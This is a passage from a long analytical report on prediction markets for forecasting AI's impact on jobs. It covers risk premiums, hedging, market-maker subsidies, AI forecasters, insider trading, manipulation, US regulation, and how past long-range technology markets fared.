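Gürkaynak and Wolfers derived the same relationship from the choices of an investor who can buy or sell such a contract. The gap between price and probability depends on her risk aversion. Logarithmic utility corresponds to a risk aversion of 1, and they say macroeconomists usually find values up to 5 plausible. At a risk aversion of 4, the 11-cent contract would cost 1.5 cents and the 33-cent contract would cost 80 cents.

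For ordinary economic news, the gap between price and probability is tiny. Gürkaynak and Wolfers studied contracts on four US data releases, including monthly job growth, and used the reaction of share prices to estimate how much each surprise changed people's wealth. A typical surprise in job growth changed it by 0.37%. Under logarithmic utility, the effect on wealth distorted prices by less than 1%, even for very unusual figures. With a risk aversion of 5, a contract on an extreme job figure might cost 2.6 cents instead of 2.5.

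A contract on the number of claims adjusters should be similarly safe, because the fate of one occupation barely changes what most traders can afford. Contracts on mass unemployment or explosive growth are the problem. For example, William MacAskill's 4-to-1 bet on growth of 15% in a single year looks good for his side if the chance of such growth is above 20%. But if their own consumption doubled when that growth occurred, their winnings would be worth half as much to them, and they would need a chance above 33%. If their opponents' consumption doubled too, the bet would suit the opponents even if they put the chance at 30%.

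### Whose money sets the price?

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models an AI breakthrough that makes the economy richer but most people poorer. In its main example, total consumption rises by 50%, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. Owners of private AI companies consume the rest. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, specified the model and had AI agents write most of the paper.

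Suppose households get 80 of every 100 units of consumption and the owners get the other 20. The breakthrough would raise the total to 150 units, with 60 going to households and 90 to owners. A contract pays $1 if the breakthrough happens, and everyone agrees the chance is 20%. Under logarithmic utility, the contract's price would be 25 cents if only households traded and 5 cents if only owners did.

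If both groups traded until neither wanted more, the price would settle at 14 cents. Households would have 72 units instead of 80 without a breakthrough, and 108 instead of 60 with one. The price would be below 20 cents because the economy as a whole is richer in the futures where the contract pays. A price of 25 cents could therefore mean that traders see a 25% chance, or that they see a 20% chance and the people best placed to sell insurance aren't trading. Chen assumes that households can't buy founders' stakes and other private AI shares, so they overpay for other assets that pay out when AI displaces them.

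Outsiders usually correct this kind of error. *Risk Premiums vs Prediction Markets*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a football match that England fans care about. The fans may accept poor odds for a bet that consoles them after a defeat, but bettors who don't mind who wins will take the other side until the price is close to the probability. But nobody is indifferent to the state of the whole economy. The post adds that the premium people pay for insurance changes over time, so an observer can't measure it once and subtract it from every later price.

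A commenter there suggested asking each trader for a second forecast, scored only in points. If a trader's two forecasts differed, she might be hedging. This would cost little to add to a subsidised AI market, though another commenter asked how to get traders to take the points seriously.

### When money stops mattering

Economists normally assume that M is above zero in every future, since otherwise somebody could get a chance of a valuable payoff for nothing. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, point out two ways AI could make this assumption false. After human extinction, nobody would be left to value a payoff. In a post-scarcity economy, where everyone can consume as much as they like, an extra dollar would be worth nothing to them.

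They also show that some price comparisons remain valid. If two assets pay on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on what traders believe about futures where money still matters, because futures where M is zero add nothing to either price. If the ratio changes, a change in the risk of extinction can't be the direct cause.

The price of an event contract is already a ratio of this kind, since it compares a dollar paid if the event happens with a dollar paid for certain. Imagine 1,000 equally likely futures, in 300 of which an AI system passes a demanding test of office work. In 100 of those 300, AI goes on to kill everyone before the contracts pay. Unemployment is high in 60 of the remaining 200. Assume for now that money has its usual value in all 900 futures with survivors:

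| | Futures that count | Price |
|---|---|---|
| AI passes the test | 200 of 900 | 22.2 cents |
| AI passes and unemployment is high | 60 of 900 | 6.7 cents |
| Second price divided by the first | 60 of 200 | 30% |

The AI contract costs 22 cents although AI passes in 30% of all futures. If traders now learn that half of the 300 futures in which AI passes end in extinction, rather than a third, the price falls to about 18 cents. Traders have only become more worried about AI progress, but a reader might conclude that it had become less likely. The conditional forecast stays at 30% if the extra disasters are spread evenly between futures with high and low unemployment.

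For the official who runs a state unemployment fund, 30% is the right figure, because she needs reserves only for futures in which people survive. But she should make sure that both contracts pay on the same date. If the AI contract paid in January 2031 and the joint contract paid a year later, the risk of a disaster in between would lower only the joint contract's price, making the ratio too low.

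Dividing the prices doesn't remove differences in M among the futures with survivors. If high unemployment halves traders' consumption, each of the 60 high-unemployment futures counts double. The ratio becomes 120 out of 260, or 46%, although the true figure is still 30%.

### Paying in shares

Hanson's split assets pay the winner in shares of a fund instead of dollars. If A is the value of a fund share at settlement, the ratio between the price of the "if" claim and the price of a whole share is:

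ratio = E[M × A × 1(event)] / E[M × A]

Suppose again that the event has a 20% chance and doubles traders' consumption, and that it also doubles the value of the fund. If it happens, each dollar is worth half as much to traders, but the winner gets twice as many dollars. The two effects cancel, so the ratio is exactly 20%, which is more accurate than the dollar contract's price of 11 cents.

Paying in shares works only for people whose consumption rises and falls with the fund. If the event doubles the fund but halves a worker's consumption, the shares pay her twice as many dollars when each dollar is worth twice as much to her. A market of such workers would push the ratio to 50%, compared with 33 cents for a contract that pays in dollars. Paying in shares therefore makes the contract more valuable as insurance but less accurate as a forecast. More cautious investors also distort the ratio.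 If their risk aversion is 2, doubling their consumption cuts the value of a dollar to a quarter, and the ratio is 11% even if the fund doubles.

An observer could correct for all this if she knew how the fund would respond to AI, but that is uncertain. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, explain that faster growth would raise companies' future profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount them, so share prices could rise or fall. Fear of extinction would lower share prices. *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* adds that a share index leaves out private companies, one of which might build the technology.

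Shares would also be useless in a future where money is useless. Joshua Fox and Robin Hanson once bet on whether the first machines to control more computing power than humans do would mostly be emulations of human brains. The loser owes whatever $3,000 invested in funds like the S&P 500 is worth by then. Fox notes in *Bets on an Extreme Future* that in an extreme future the bettors and the currency may no longer exist or may have changed beyond recognition. He and Hanson agreed to cancel the bet if its terms no longer make much sense, so it covers only futures that remain fairly familiar.

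### Settling on early signs

Another approach is to settle the contract before AI changes what money is worth. For example, a contract could pay when labour force participation falls below 58%, rather than below 10%. Fox suggests betting on milestones, on technology trends such as the price of computing power, or on the odds people will offer when the event is closer. *Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* considers contracts on near misses, because someone who bets on an existential disaster can make money only if it happens.

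Such a contract forecasts only a sign of the event. To forecast the event itself, someone has to estimate how often a fall below 58% leads to one below 10%, and a market on that second step would have the original problem. Near misses are especially hard to interpret, because several AI accidents that engineers stop in time may show either that disaster is close or that the safeguards work. A sudden disaster might also come without any near miss.

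Reliable early signs also change what money is worth. If an AI passing a test convinced everyone that great wealth was two years away, people would start spending more immediately, and a dollar paid on the day of the test would already be worth less to them. A more reliable sign would bring forward more of this distortion.

In *Refuge Markets*, Hanson proposed a different sign, the price of a ticket to a shelter that could save its holder from a catastrophe. The ticket is most valuable when money is about to become worthless. Its price would also rise with general wealth, so in *Compare Refuge, Resort* he suggested trading shelter tickets for holiday resort tickets and watching the ratio. This roughly cancels the effects of wealth and interest rates. He acknowledged that the price would still depend on whether holders could arrive in time and whether the shelter would honour their tickets.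 Fox adds that tickets are informative only about disasters that a shelter can protect people from. Those might include a war fought with AI weapons, but probably not an AI system trying to kill everyone.

### Paying the pessimist first

Someone who expects the world to end can still enjoy money today. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan used this fact to bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to destroy humanity. Caplan paid $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second bet with the same deadline, in which Caplan paid another pessimist $250 and will receive $500 if he wins.

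If the world survives, the first bet earns Caplan about 5.5% a year above inflation and the second at least 19%. If he could have earned 2% above inflation on a safe bond instead, he would break even on the first bet at a 35% chance of disaster and on the second at about 46%. These figures assume that the pessimist will certainly pay if the world survives. If there were a one-in-five chance that he couldn't, the break-even chance of disaster on the second bet would fall from 46% to 32%. The terms of the bet therefore depend partly on the pessimist's credit risk.

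Requiring collateral makes repayment more certain, but it defeats the purpose of giving the person who expects doom money to use now. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us all by the end of 2027* describes a bet of this type with Colbourn, who expected AGI within five years and thought it about 90% likely to lead to doom. A commenter on the post objected that Colbourn would have to lock up twice the stake, plus extra collateral, to have the stake available now. He would do better to give away his own savings at once. But if he spends everything, his opponent has only his promise to repay.

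A pessimist can also borrow. As a reader commented on the economics website Econlib (2012), anyone who expects the world to end needs only a debt with a long enough term. Somebody who can get a mortgage at 3% above inflation has no reason to accept 19% from Caplan. Colbourn said he could only get loans secured on cryptocurrency, at about 10%. Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years, and suggests that they would if they took their own view seriously. His argument is weaker for anyone less certain than Colbourn, because a person who puts the chance of disaster at 30% still expects a 70% chance of having to repay the debt.

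Even a large market in such bets would combine very different beliefs. Someone who expects AI to make her so rich by 2030 that $500 means nothing would be as willing to take Caplan's money as someone who expects to be dead by then. Chow and colleagues argue similarly that people who expect either outcome have less reason to save, which should raise real interest rates. This is why Andrews and Farboodi looked for evidence of beliefs about AI in bond yields.

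An exchange would also struggle to list these bets. It can guarantee an ordinary event contract because it holds both sides' money until settlement, but in these bets the pessimist must be free to spend the money before then.

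## Who would trade, who would pay, and what could corrupt the price?

People may not trade an ordinary contract on employment even if the exchange guarantees payment. *Trading on Tomorrow* (2026), an industry survey by the law firm Katten, reports that economic contracts are under 1% of those listed on the major platforms. Sport and cryptocurrencies make up 86–87% of the market on the largest US exchanges.

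### Who is on the other side?

Suppose an economist studies insurers and concludes that employment of claims adjusters has a 40% chance of falling below the threshold in a contract that trades at 20 cents. She can profit only if somebody sells to her near that price, and a seller who suspects that she knows more will refuse. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved an extreme version of this in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982). If traders start with the same beliefs and have already shared their risks as well as they can, private information alone gives them no reason to trade, because each treats the other's offer as a warning. Real traders start with different beliefs, so some trade happens. But specialists earn money most reliably from people who trade for reasons other than private information.

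Sports betting attracts fans who bet for fun, but few of them would wait five years for an occupational survey to settle a bet. That leaves hedgers, who trade to reduce a risk they already have. A college that expects to lose $1 million in fees if bookkeeping jobs collapse could buy a million YES contracts at 20 cents, each paying $1 if the collapse happens. The college would pay $200,000, and the sellers would have to put up the other $800,000. Katten lists the difficulty of finding such sellers, especially for rare events, among the main obstacles to hedging with event contracts.

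The contract would also be a poor hedge for the college, because students may abandon bookkeeping courses years before employers cut bookkeeping jobs. The college would then lose fees while the contract paid nothing. Employers are the natural sellers, since they save on salaries in the scenarios where the contract pays. But they have little reason to sell it, because they can protect themselves against staffing risks by hiring more slowly.

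Empiricrafting describes thin trading as a coordination problem. Traders avoid a thin market because they can't get in or out without moving the price, and their absence keeps it thin. A sponsor can break this cycle by paying for liquidity until enough people trade without the subsidy.

### Three kinds of subsidy

A sponsor can pay people to post orders, for example by sharing $5,000 a month among traders who keep offers to buy and sell within 2 cents of the middle price. Polymarket already has a sponsorship feature, and Empiricrafting expects that Kalshi may add one. The sponsor knows her cost in advance and takes no position. But the traders who post orders lose money whenever a better-informed trader accepts one, so they will demand a reward that covers those losses. They can also cancel their orders when the price matters most, such as in the hour before a laboratory announces a new model.

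Alternatively, the sponsor can use her own money to both buy and sell contracts. Say she offers to buy 100,000 YES contracts at 18 cents and to sell 100,000 at 22. She must set aside $18,000 for the purchases and $78,000 for the sales, since each contract she sells brings in 22 cents and may cost her $1. The economist would buy all 100,000 contracts offered at 22 cents, and if her 40% estimate is right, the sponsor loses $18,000 on average. The sponsor must then forecast employment to price her next orders, or hire a trading firm to do so, even though she set up the market because she couldn't make that forecast.

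An automated market maker removes that decision. It is a formula that always quotes a price and raises it as people buy. The best known is Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, which starts from a cost function:

C(q) = b × ln(exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b) + … + exp(qₙ/b))

Here *q*ᵢ is the number of contracts on outcome *i* that traders hold, and *b* is a number the sponsor chooses. A trader pays the amount by which her purchase increases C. The current price of a contract on outcome *i* is exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*) divided by the sum of the same expression for all *n* outcomes, so the prices add up to $1.

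The sponsor can lose at most *b* ln *n*, however many contracts traders buy, provided all *n* outcomes start at the same price. With two outcomes, YES and NO, and *b* = $100,000, both prices start at 50 cents and C starts at $100,000 × ln 2, or $69,315. If traders buy a very large number *Q* of YES contracts, C rises to almost exactly *Q* dollars, so they pay about *Q* − $69,315. If YES happens, they collect *Q* dollars and the sponsor loses about $69,315.

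A larger *b* makes the price harder to move. To push YES from 20 to 40 cents, the economist pays:

$100,000 × ln(0.80/0.60) = $28,768

If a trader buys 98,083 contracts at an average of about 29 cents and the true chance is 40%, she collects $39,233 on average, for a gain of $10,465. Small corrections earn far less. A trader who correctly moves the price from 20 to 25 cents gains only $738 on average.

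The sponsor also has to choose a starting price. If everyone already puts the chance at about 20% and the market opens at 50 cents, the first trader earns an average of $19,274 without giving the sponsor any new information. Opening at 20 cents avoids this waste but raises the maximum loss to $160,944, because traders can buy YES contracts at a lower price and the event may happen.

This kind of subsidy doesn't solve the problem that traders must wait years to be paid. If the economist can earn 4% a year on bonds and the contract pays no interest, she stops buying a five-year contract at about 33 cents, even though she expects it to pay 40 on average. Increasing *b* raises her profit but doesn't change the price at which she stops. A sponsor of long contracts therefore needs to pay interest as well as provide liquidity. Margin, which lets traders put up only part of their maximum loss, would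 also help, and Katten reports that the CFTC has approved it on at least one platform. But the exchange must then rely on losing traders to pay the rest, perhaps during an economic upheaval.

An automated market maker seems best suited to hundreds of obscure occupations, since nobody has to watch each one, but it can't provide much insurance. If the college tried to buy its million contracts from one with *b* = $100,000, the price would rise from 20 cents to nearly $1 and the purchase would cost about $839,000. For a few widely followed figures, such as the unemployment rate, paying competing traders to post orders would probably work better.

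### What would $10 million cover?

Covering employment and wages in every US occupation at all three proposed horizons would take 4,980 contracts. The table shows the sponsor's maximum loss if each contract has two outcomes that start at 50 cents. The last column shows the average gain for a trader who correctly moves a price from 20 to 40 cents, before any cost of waiting.

| Occupations | Contracts | *b* | Maximum loss | Reward for the correction |
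|---|---|---|---|---|
| 830 | 4,980 | $100,000 | $345 million | $10,465 |
| 830 | 4,980 | $10,000 | $34.5 million | $1,047 |
| 830 | 4,980 | $2,900 | $10 million | $303 |
| 24 | 144 | $100,000 | $10 million | $10,465 |

The $10 million that Fradkin and Karger have in mind could cover two dozen occupations properly, but covering every occupation would leave too little for each. An economist won't spend weeks modelling an occupation for $303. Splitting each contract into ten bands to show a range of outcomes would more than triple the maximum loss at the same *b*.

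The sponsor's average loss could be much smaller than the maximum, depending on when trading stops. If the market maker stays open until the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its figure, traders will buy the winning side almost up to $1 as soon as the result is obvious. The sponsor will then lose nearly the full $69,315, mostly to whoever trades fastest. Suppose she closes the market maker earlier, when the favoured side stands at 70 cents, and that such favourites win 70% of the time. Her average loss is then $8,228, about an eighth of the maximum. She still has to reserve the full amount, but on average she gets most of it back and can use it for the next year's contracts.

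Nobody knows what level of reward would produce good forecasts. The pilot described on Manifund would compare several kinds of subsidy, including staged prizes. A sensible trial would give similar occupations very different values of *b* and check which prices respond to news about hiring, whereas comparing their accuracy would take years.

Sponsors are hard to find because the price is public. A university that uses the accountant contract to plan its courses benefits just as much if it didn't help pay for it. Philanthropists or governments have a good reason to contribute, since they care about the benefit to everyone. AI laboratories have the money and an interest in the answer, but that interest also gives them a conflict of interest.

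### Can AI supply the missing traders?

AI forecasters change these sums because they make research cheap. Most consist of a general language model with software that guides it in finding and weighing evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in mid-2026, describes asking one from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the US will halve by 2040. The forecaster started three sub-agents, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. This took five minutes and cost $8.

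At that price, a forecast for all 4,980 contracts costs about $40,000, and monthly updates cost about $480,000 a year. An AI trader would find it worthwhile to collect a $303 reward that an economist would ignore. The AI trader could also follow hundreds of small occupations at once, which no human specialist would do.

The best AI forecasters were roughly level with the best humans by mid-2026. In the spring Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions, people took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the summer contest, that system had fallen to around 40th, which suggests that luck has a large effect on a single season's rankings. AI did better in finance, where Preseen's system beat every human in Metaculus's Market Pulse contest. A founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He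 didn't expect to repeat this, because his system had already made most of the easy profits.

That money came from other traders' mistakes. Careless traders put almost no money into a market on claims adjusters, so AI traders would come for the subsidy, and the sponsor would be buying their forecasts indirectly. She could buy the forecasts directly for $8 each. The market is a better purchase only if it attracts people or systems that know something the standard ones don't, or if the risk of losing money makes operators check their systems' forecasts more carefully.

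The contests also provide little evidence of accuracy five years ahead. Most of their questions settle within months, which gives developers quick feedback for improving their systems, but a forecast of occupational employment in 2031 can't be checked until 2032. Astral Codex Ten doubts that AI forecasters are reliable on long-range social questions. It accepts neither the 1% nor the 2.2% chance that two of them gave for a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres. It also notes that AI experts have previously beaten top general forecasters at predicting the course of AI.

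#### When the traders share their errors

Many AI traders could add very little information if they make the same mistakes. Suppose *K* forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation *r*. Averaging them reduces the random error only as much as this number of independent forecasters would:

effective number = K / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.2, 100 forecasters are worth about 4.8 independent ones. At 0.8, they are worth 1.25, so the last 99 together add only a quarter of an independent forecaster. The correlation among AI forecasters on long questions is unknown, but there is reason to expect a high one, because developers build them on a few leading models that learned from much the same text and search the same websites. On the question about colds, Preseen's system gave 8.8%, FutureSearch gave 7%, and a human expert gave 5–10%. They may agree because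 all three are right, or because all three relied on the same published evidence.

The same error could also affect every contract. If every model overestimates how fast firms reorganise around AI, the prices for accountants, adjusters and bookkeepers will all be wrong in the same direction, and a student comparing them will see nothing odd. Trading volume will also look healthy. A reader of Empiricrafting warned that a handful of like-minded sponsors could create the same danger by producing a narrow spread and plenty of volume without adding information.

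A market protects against a shared error in a way that a simple average can't, because someone who spots the error can bet against it. The more money the AI traders have committed, the more she can win, but she needs enough capital and must be able to wait.

### Insiders

Staff at AI labs know the most about what AI will soon be able to do. A price that includes their knowledge would be more accurate, which is why Hanson has argued for letting insiders trade. But insiders also win money from other traders, which drives away the people they need to trade with.

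Suppose, for example, that a laboratory will either release a model this month or not, and outsiders put the chance at 50%. One trader in ten is an insider who knows the answer, and the rest buy or sell at random. A market maker who sells a YES contract, which pays $1 if the model is released, must allow for the possibility that the buyer is an insider. Given that someone wants to buy, the chance of a release is 55%, so the market maker must charge 55 cents to break even and can pay a seller only 45. If half of the traders are insiders, the market maker must charge 75 cents and can pay only 25. An ordinary trader then gives up 25 cents on each contract worth 50 cents, and most would stop trading.

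OpenAI has already fired an employee who, according to an internal message obtained by Wired, used confidential company information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. Wired's report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, also describes 13 new accounts that together bet $309,486 on the right outcome shortly before OpenAI launched a web browser. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI staff owned the accounts.

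In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with fraud and money laundering. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. He allegedly traded on Google's unpublished ranking of the year's most searched people, according to Akin Gump's *DOJ and CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases in Prediction Markets* (2026), so the information was unrelated to AI.

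The CFTC had set out its position that February. Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* (2026) explains that a trader may break federal law if she can influence the outcome or uses confidential information in breach of a duty, such as one she owes her employer. In April, the commission brought its first insider trading case over event contracts, against a US Army soldier who allegedly bet about $30,000 on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and made more than $400,000.

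The employer rule weakens Hayek's argument as it applies to labour markets. An insurer's office manager who has decided not to replace three clerks may break the law by trading on that plan, because it is her employer's confidential information. The insurer itself could probably trade on its own plans, much as a grain company trades on what it knows about its inventory. Analysts can also infer such plans from job advertisements and interviews. The price can still include some of Hayek's local knowledge, but incorporating it will take more time and money.

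Fradkin and Karger are considering whether to exclude employees of leading AI companies. This seems wise for capability contracts that settle within months, because staff often know the outcome and sometimes control it, and outsiders will learn it soon anyway. The case is weaker for a contract on how many claims adjusters are employed in 2031. An engineer at an AI company has no special knowledge of insurers' hiring, and her general view of where AI is heading is what the sponsor wants to buy. That contract should instead exclude the government statisticians who see the employment figure before publication.

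Enforcing any exclusion requires knowing who the traders are. Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, reports that exchanges must collect data on traders' identities under a reporting system that starts on 29 January 2027. This should help on licensed US exchanges, but it won't stop an employee from passing information to a friend who then trades on it.

### Manipulation

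Someone might also trade at a loss to change what the public believes. Suppose Congress is debating a tax on automation, and a contract on mass job losses trades at 20 cents, matching the true probability of 20%. A company that opposes the tax wants to push the price down to 5 cents. With *b* = $100,000, it must spend $138,629 on NO contracts. If the job losses don't happen, the contracts pay $155,814, a profit of about $17,000. If they do happen, the company loses its whole stake. Its average loss is about $14,000, far less than a lobbying campaign would cost.

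A trader who believes the probability is 20% can buy YES at 5 cents and expect to gain about $14,000 at the company's expense by pushing the price back up. Manipulation therefore attracts informed traders, as a subsidy does, if they notice it and have money available.

Correcting a price that is too high takes more capital. Suppose a campaign group that wants the tax pushes the same contract from 20 to 60 cents. A trader who knows this is too high must buy NO contracts to correct it. With five years to wait and no interest on her money, she will stop buying when YES is still at about 34 cents. In this model, part of an upward push can last when the horizon is long, even if every other trader knows the price is too high.

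Experiments have produced mixed results on how well traders resist manipulation. In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006), Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter gave some participants a reason to push the price up. Prices stayed as accurate as before because the other participants adjusted the offers they would accept. But those other participants knew that manipulators were present and which way they would push, whereas traders in a real AI market might know neither.

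Colin Camerer tested manipulation in a real market in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (1998). He placed bets of $500 or $1,000 at racetracks and cancelled them before the race. The bets visibly moved the odds, but other bettors' reactions roughly offset one another, leaving almost no net effect. Horse races have an experienced crowd and settle within minutes.

The closest test to a thin market on AI is *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), in which Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi randomly moved prices in 817 markets on Manifold. The effects faded but were still visible 60 days later. They were smaller in markets with more traders, more volume and an outside source of probabilities. Manifold uses play money, so traders had less reason to correct the prices than they would with real money. Even so, a contract on adjusters in 2031 would have few traders, little volume and no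 outside estimate, the conditions in which manipulation lasted longest.

People can also interfere with the evidence that settles a contract. Astral Codex Ten mentions gamblers who threatened journalists to suppress information that would have made them lose, but describes such cases as rare. People have fewer opportunities to interfere with national employment figures than with a news report.

#### Sponsors with a preference

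An AI laboratory that pays for a market may want particular prices. High prices on capability contracts could impress investors, and low prices on job losses could calm legislators. The laboratory could pursue these results without trading, by funding only questions likely to produce them, choosing thresholds so extreme that the prices look reassuring, or withdrawing its subsidy when a price becomes embarrassing.

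Paying for orders or providing an automated market maker doesn't give a sponsor control of the price, because traders still profit by correcting it. So the choice of questions needs the most protection. Laboratories could pay into a common fund for a fixed number of years, with an independent group choosing the contracts and donors banned from trading. The plan on Manifund includes independent review of settlements and rules on conflicts of interest. It should also require sponsors to commit their money before anyone knows the prices.

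### Can a US exchange list these contracts?

Contracts on national employment appear safe under federal law as of December 2026. The Commodity Exchange Act allows the CFTC to prohibit event contracts that involve certain activities, including war, terrorism, assassination and gaming, if it finds them contrary to the public interest. In June, the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) proposed new rules for these decisions. The proposal generally excluded contracts on economic indicators such as inflation, GDP and unemployment, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Proposes New Rules for Events Contracts on Prediction Markets*. Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reports that the commission approved the final rule on 4 December. Even without a specific exclusion, a contract on the number of claims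 adjusters seems unlikely to involve any of the listed activities, though one on an AI-assisted terrorist attack clearly would.

The states are a greater source of uncertainty. Several want to apply their gambling laws to Kalshi's sports contracts, but Kalshi argues that the contracts are swaps, a type of derivative that only the CFTC may regulate. In April the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that Kalshi would probably win this argument against New Jersey (Bloomberg Government, *Kalshi Stays Free of New Jersey Regs With Appeals Court Win*, 2026). In August the Ninth Circuit sided with Nevada against Kalshi. Three appeals courts have split two to one on the issue, and three petitions are before the Supreme Court (Vladeck, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, 2026). Utah has gone further and charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies, a day after the CFTC sued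 to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against the company.

Contracts on employment levels fit the federal definition of a swap much better than football bets do. The definition covers payments that depend on events "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence", and a fall in national employment plainly has one. A ruling against sports contracts could still hurt employment contracts even if it didn't change their legal status, because an exchange that loses most of its business has less money to spend on markets that few people trade.

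Contracts about a single AI company need separate legal advice. Katten notes that swaps based on one company's securities may fall under the Securities and Exchange Commission instead of the CFTC. A contract on whether a laboratory's share price will halve would probably raise this problem, but one on how many Americans work as bookkeepers would not. Fradkin and Karger could therefore begin with contracts on national labour statistics on a licensed exchange while the courts settle the dispute over sport.

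## What have past markets on long-range technology questions shown?

Markets on AI and employment are too new to have settled any five-year contracts, so evidence of how accurate they might be has to come from older technology markets. In the 1990s, people traded contracts on when a computer would beat the best players of the board game Go and when engineers would build nanoscale robots. Many of those contracts' deadlines have now passed.

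### Real money at the Foresight Institute

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, opened a small real-money market at its 1999 gathering of Senior Associates, and only these members could trade. Software faults then kept the market closed for months. At the 2000 gathering, members added $1,300, and the organisers put the money in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

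The Foresight Institute reported each price as a range between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell a coupon that pays 100 if the claim comes true.

| Claim | After the 1999 gathering | After the 2000 gathering | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone wins the Feynman Grand Prize by 2010 | 15–18% | 25–30% | No |
| Someone wins it by 2015 | 30–40% | 40–50% | No |
| Someone wins it by 2020 | 60–65% | 65–75% | No |
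| Someone makes reliable computing elements by protein synthesis by 2015 | 81–94% | 50–60% | Depends on the judge |
| An upload happens before 2030 | | 20–60% | Open |
| The first intelligence in a computer is an upload | | 52–55% | Probably no |
| World product doubles between 2025 and 2030 | 30–38% | 25–50% | Open, but unlikely |

The Feynman Grand Prize offers $250,000 for building a nanometre-scale robotic arm and computing device. At the 2000 gathering, one trader thought an award by 2015 was nearly certain and bought every coupon on sale for less than 90. Other traders quickly bid prices back down, but the prices for all three dates still ended up higher than before. With the midpoint of each range as the forecast, the average squared error across the three claims was 0.18 before this episode and 0.26 after it, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% on every claim.

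The three failed claims count as only one result, because if nobody had won by 2020, nobody had won by 2010 or 2015 either. A price of 70% also left a 30% chance that nobody would win. If an observer thought 70% and 35% were equally likely to be the right figure, learning that nobody won by 2020 should raise her confidence in the lower figure only from 50% to 68%.

In 2000, a sceptic could have paid 35 for a bet that returned 100 if no award was made by 2020, a gain of 5.4% a year on top of whatever the S&P 500 fund earned. The fund's earnings already compensated traders for most of the wait, so locked-up capital is a poor explanation for the high price of a bet on the award. A likelier explanation is that only supporters of a nanotechnology organisation could trade. A chemist who thought nanoscale robots were a fantasy had no reason to join, and the market was so small that she could have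 won only a few hundred dollars after 20 years.

The claim on protein synthesis shows how hard it is to settle a technology question worded 15 years in advance. In 2013, a team at Stanford University built logic gates from DNA and enzymes inside living bacteria. Biologists at the University of Washington did not design proteins that themselves work as logic gates until 2020. A judge would settle the claim as YES if the bacteria count, but as NO if the computing elements must be made of protein.

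An upload is an intelligence created by reading the structure of a particular brain into a computer. Nobody has uploaded a person, so that claim has three years left. The 20–60% range was too wide to be very informative. Another claim was that the first intelligence in a computer would be an upload. Today's AI systems don't copy any individual brain, so anyone who counts them as intelligent would have to settle that claim as NO.

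#### A bet on explosive growth

Hanson wrote the claim on world product, the total output of the world economy. He suggested that a fall in the economy's doubling time from 15 years to 5 would signal a fundamental change. This means annual growth rising from 4.7% to 14.9%. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year. If 2026 is similar, growth would have to average about 18% over the next four years for output to double in five.

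The midpoint of the price range was 34% in 1999 and 37.5% in 2000. In the 2026 bet on explosive growth, MacAskill breaks even at a probability of 20%, and he wins if just one country has one year of 15% growth by the end of 2033. Members of the Foresight Institute were therefore paying almost twice as much for a far more demanding event. The claim has no official result yet, but those prices now look much too high.

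### Play money on the Foresight Exchange

The Foresight Exchange was a separate venture from the Foresight Institute's market, despite the similar name. According to its history at Ars Electronica, an Austrian arts festival, a group in Calgary read Hanson's article in *Extropy* and began building a play-money version for the web in 1994. Hanson later counted more than 1,500 players and 200 questions. *Status of Idea Futures Project*, by the exchange's administrator, Kittlitz (1999), reports that the exchange's software also ran the institute's market.

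In *The real power of artificial markets*, a letter to *Science*, Pennock, Lawrence and colleagues (2001) compared the exchange's past prices with outcomes and found that prices "strongly correlate with observed outcome frequencies". According to the study's press release, NEC Research Institute's *The power of play* (2001), about one in five of the claims priced at around 20% came true. That is good calibration for a game played without real money, and it is the best evidence from this period that such markets can forecast science at all.

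But the exchange was only about six years old, so no settled claim could have run longer than that. Scoring only settled claims also creates a bias when deadlines are distant. A claim that something will happen by 2020 can settle as YES as soon as it happens, but can't settle as NO until 2020 is over.

Suppose there are 100 claims, each on whether an event will happen within 20 years. Each trades at 40 cents and has a 40% chance of coming true, with that chance spread evenly over the 20 years. After six years, 12 claims have settled as YES and none as NO. Someone scoring only the settled claims would see that all of them came true at a price of 40 cents and conclude that the price was much too low. If the true chance were only 20%, six claims would have settled by then, again all as YES. The scorer would reach the same conclusion, even though the price was twice what it should have been.

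#### How the long claims turned out

Enough time has passed to check a few of the exchange's long-range prices against events. The computer scientist Hal Finney's message *Re: Computers and games* (1997) gives the price of a claim that a computer would become Go champion before 2020. The NEC press release gives three more, from early 2001. The table adds the longest Feynman claim from the Foresight Institute's market.

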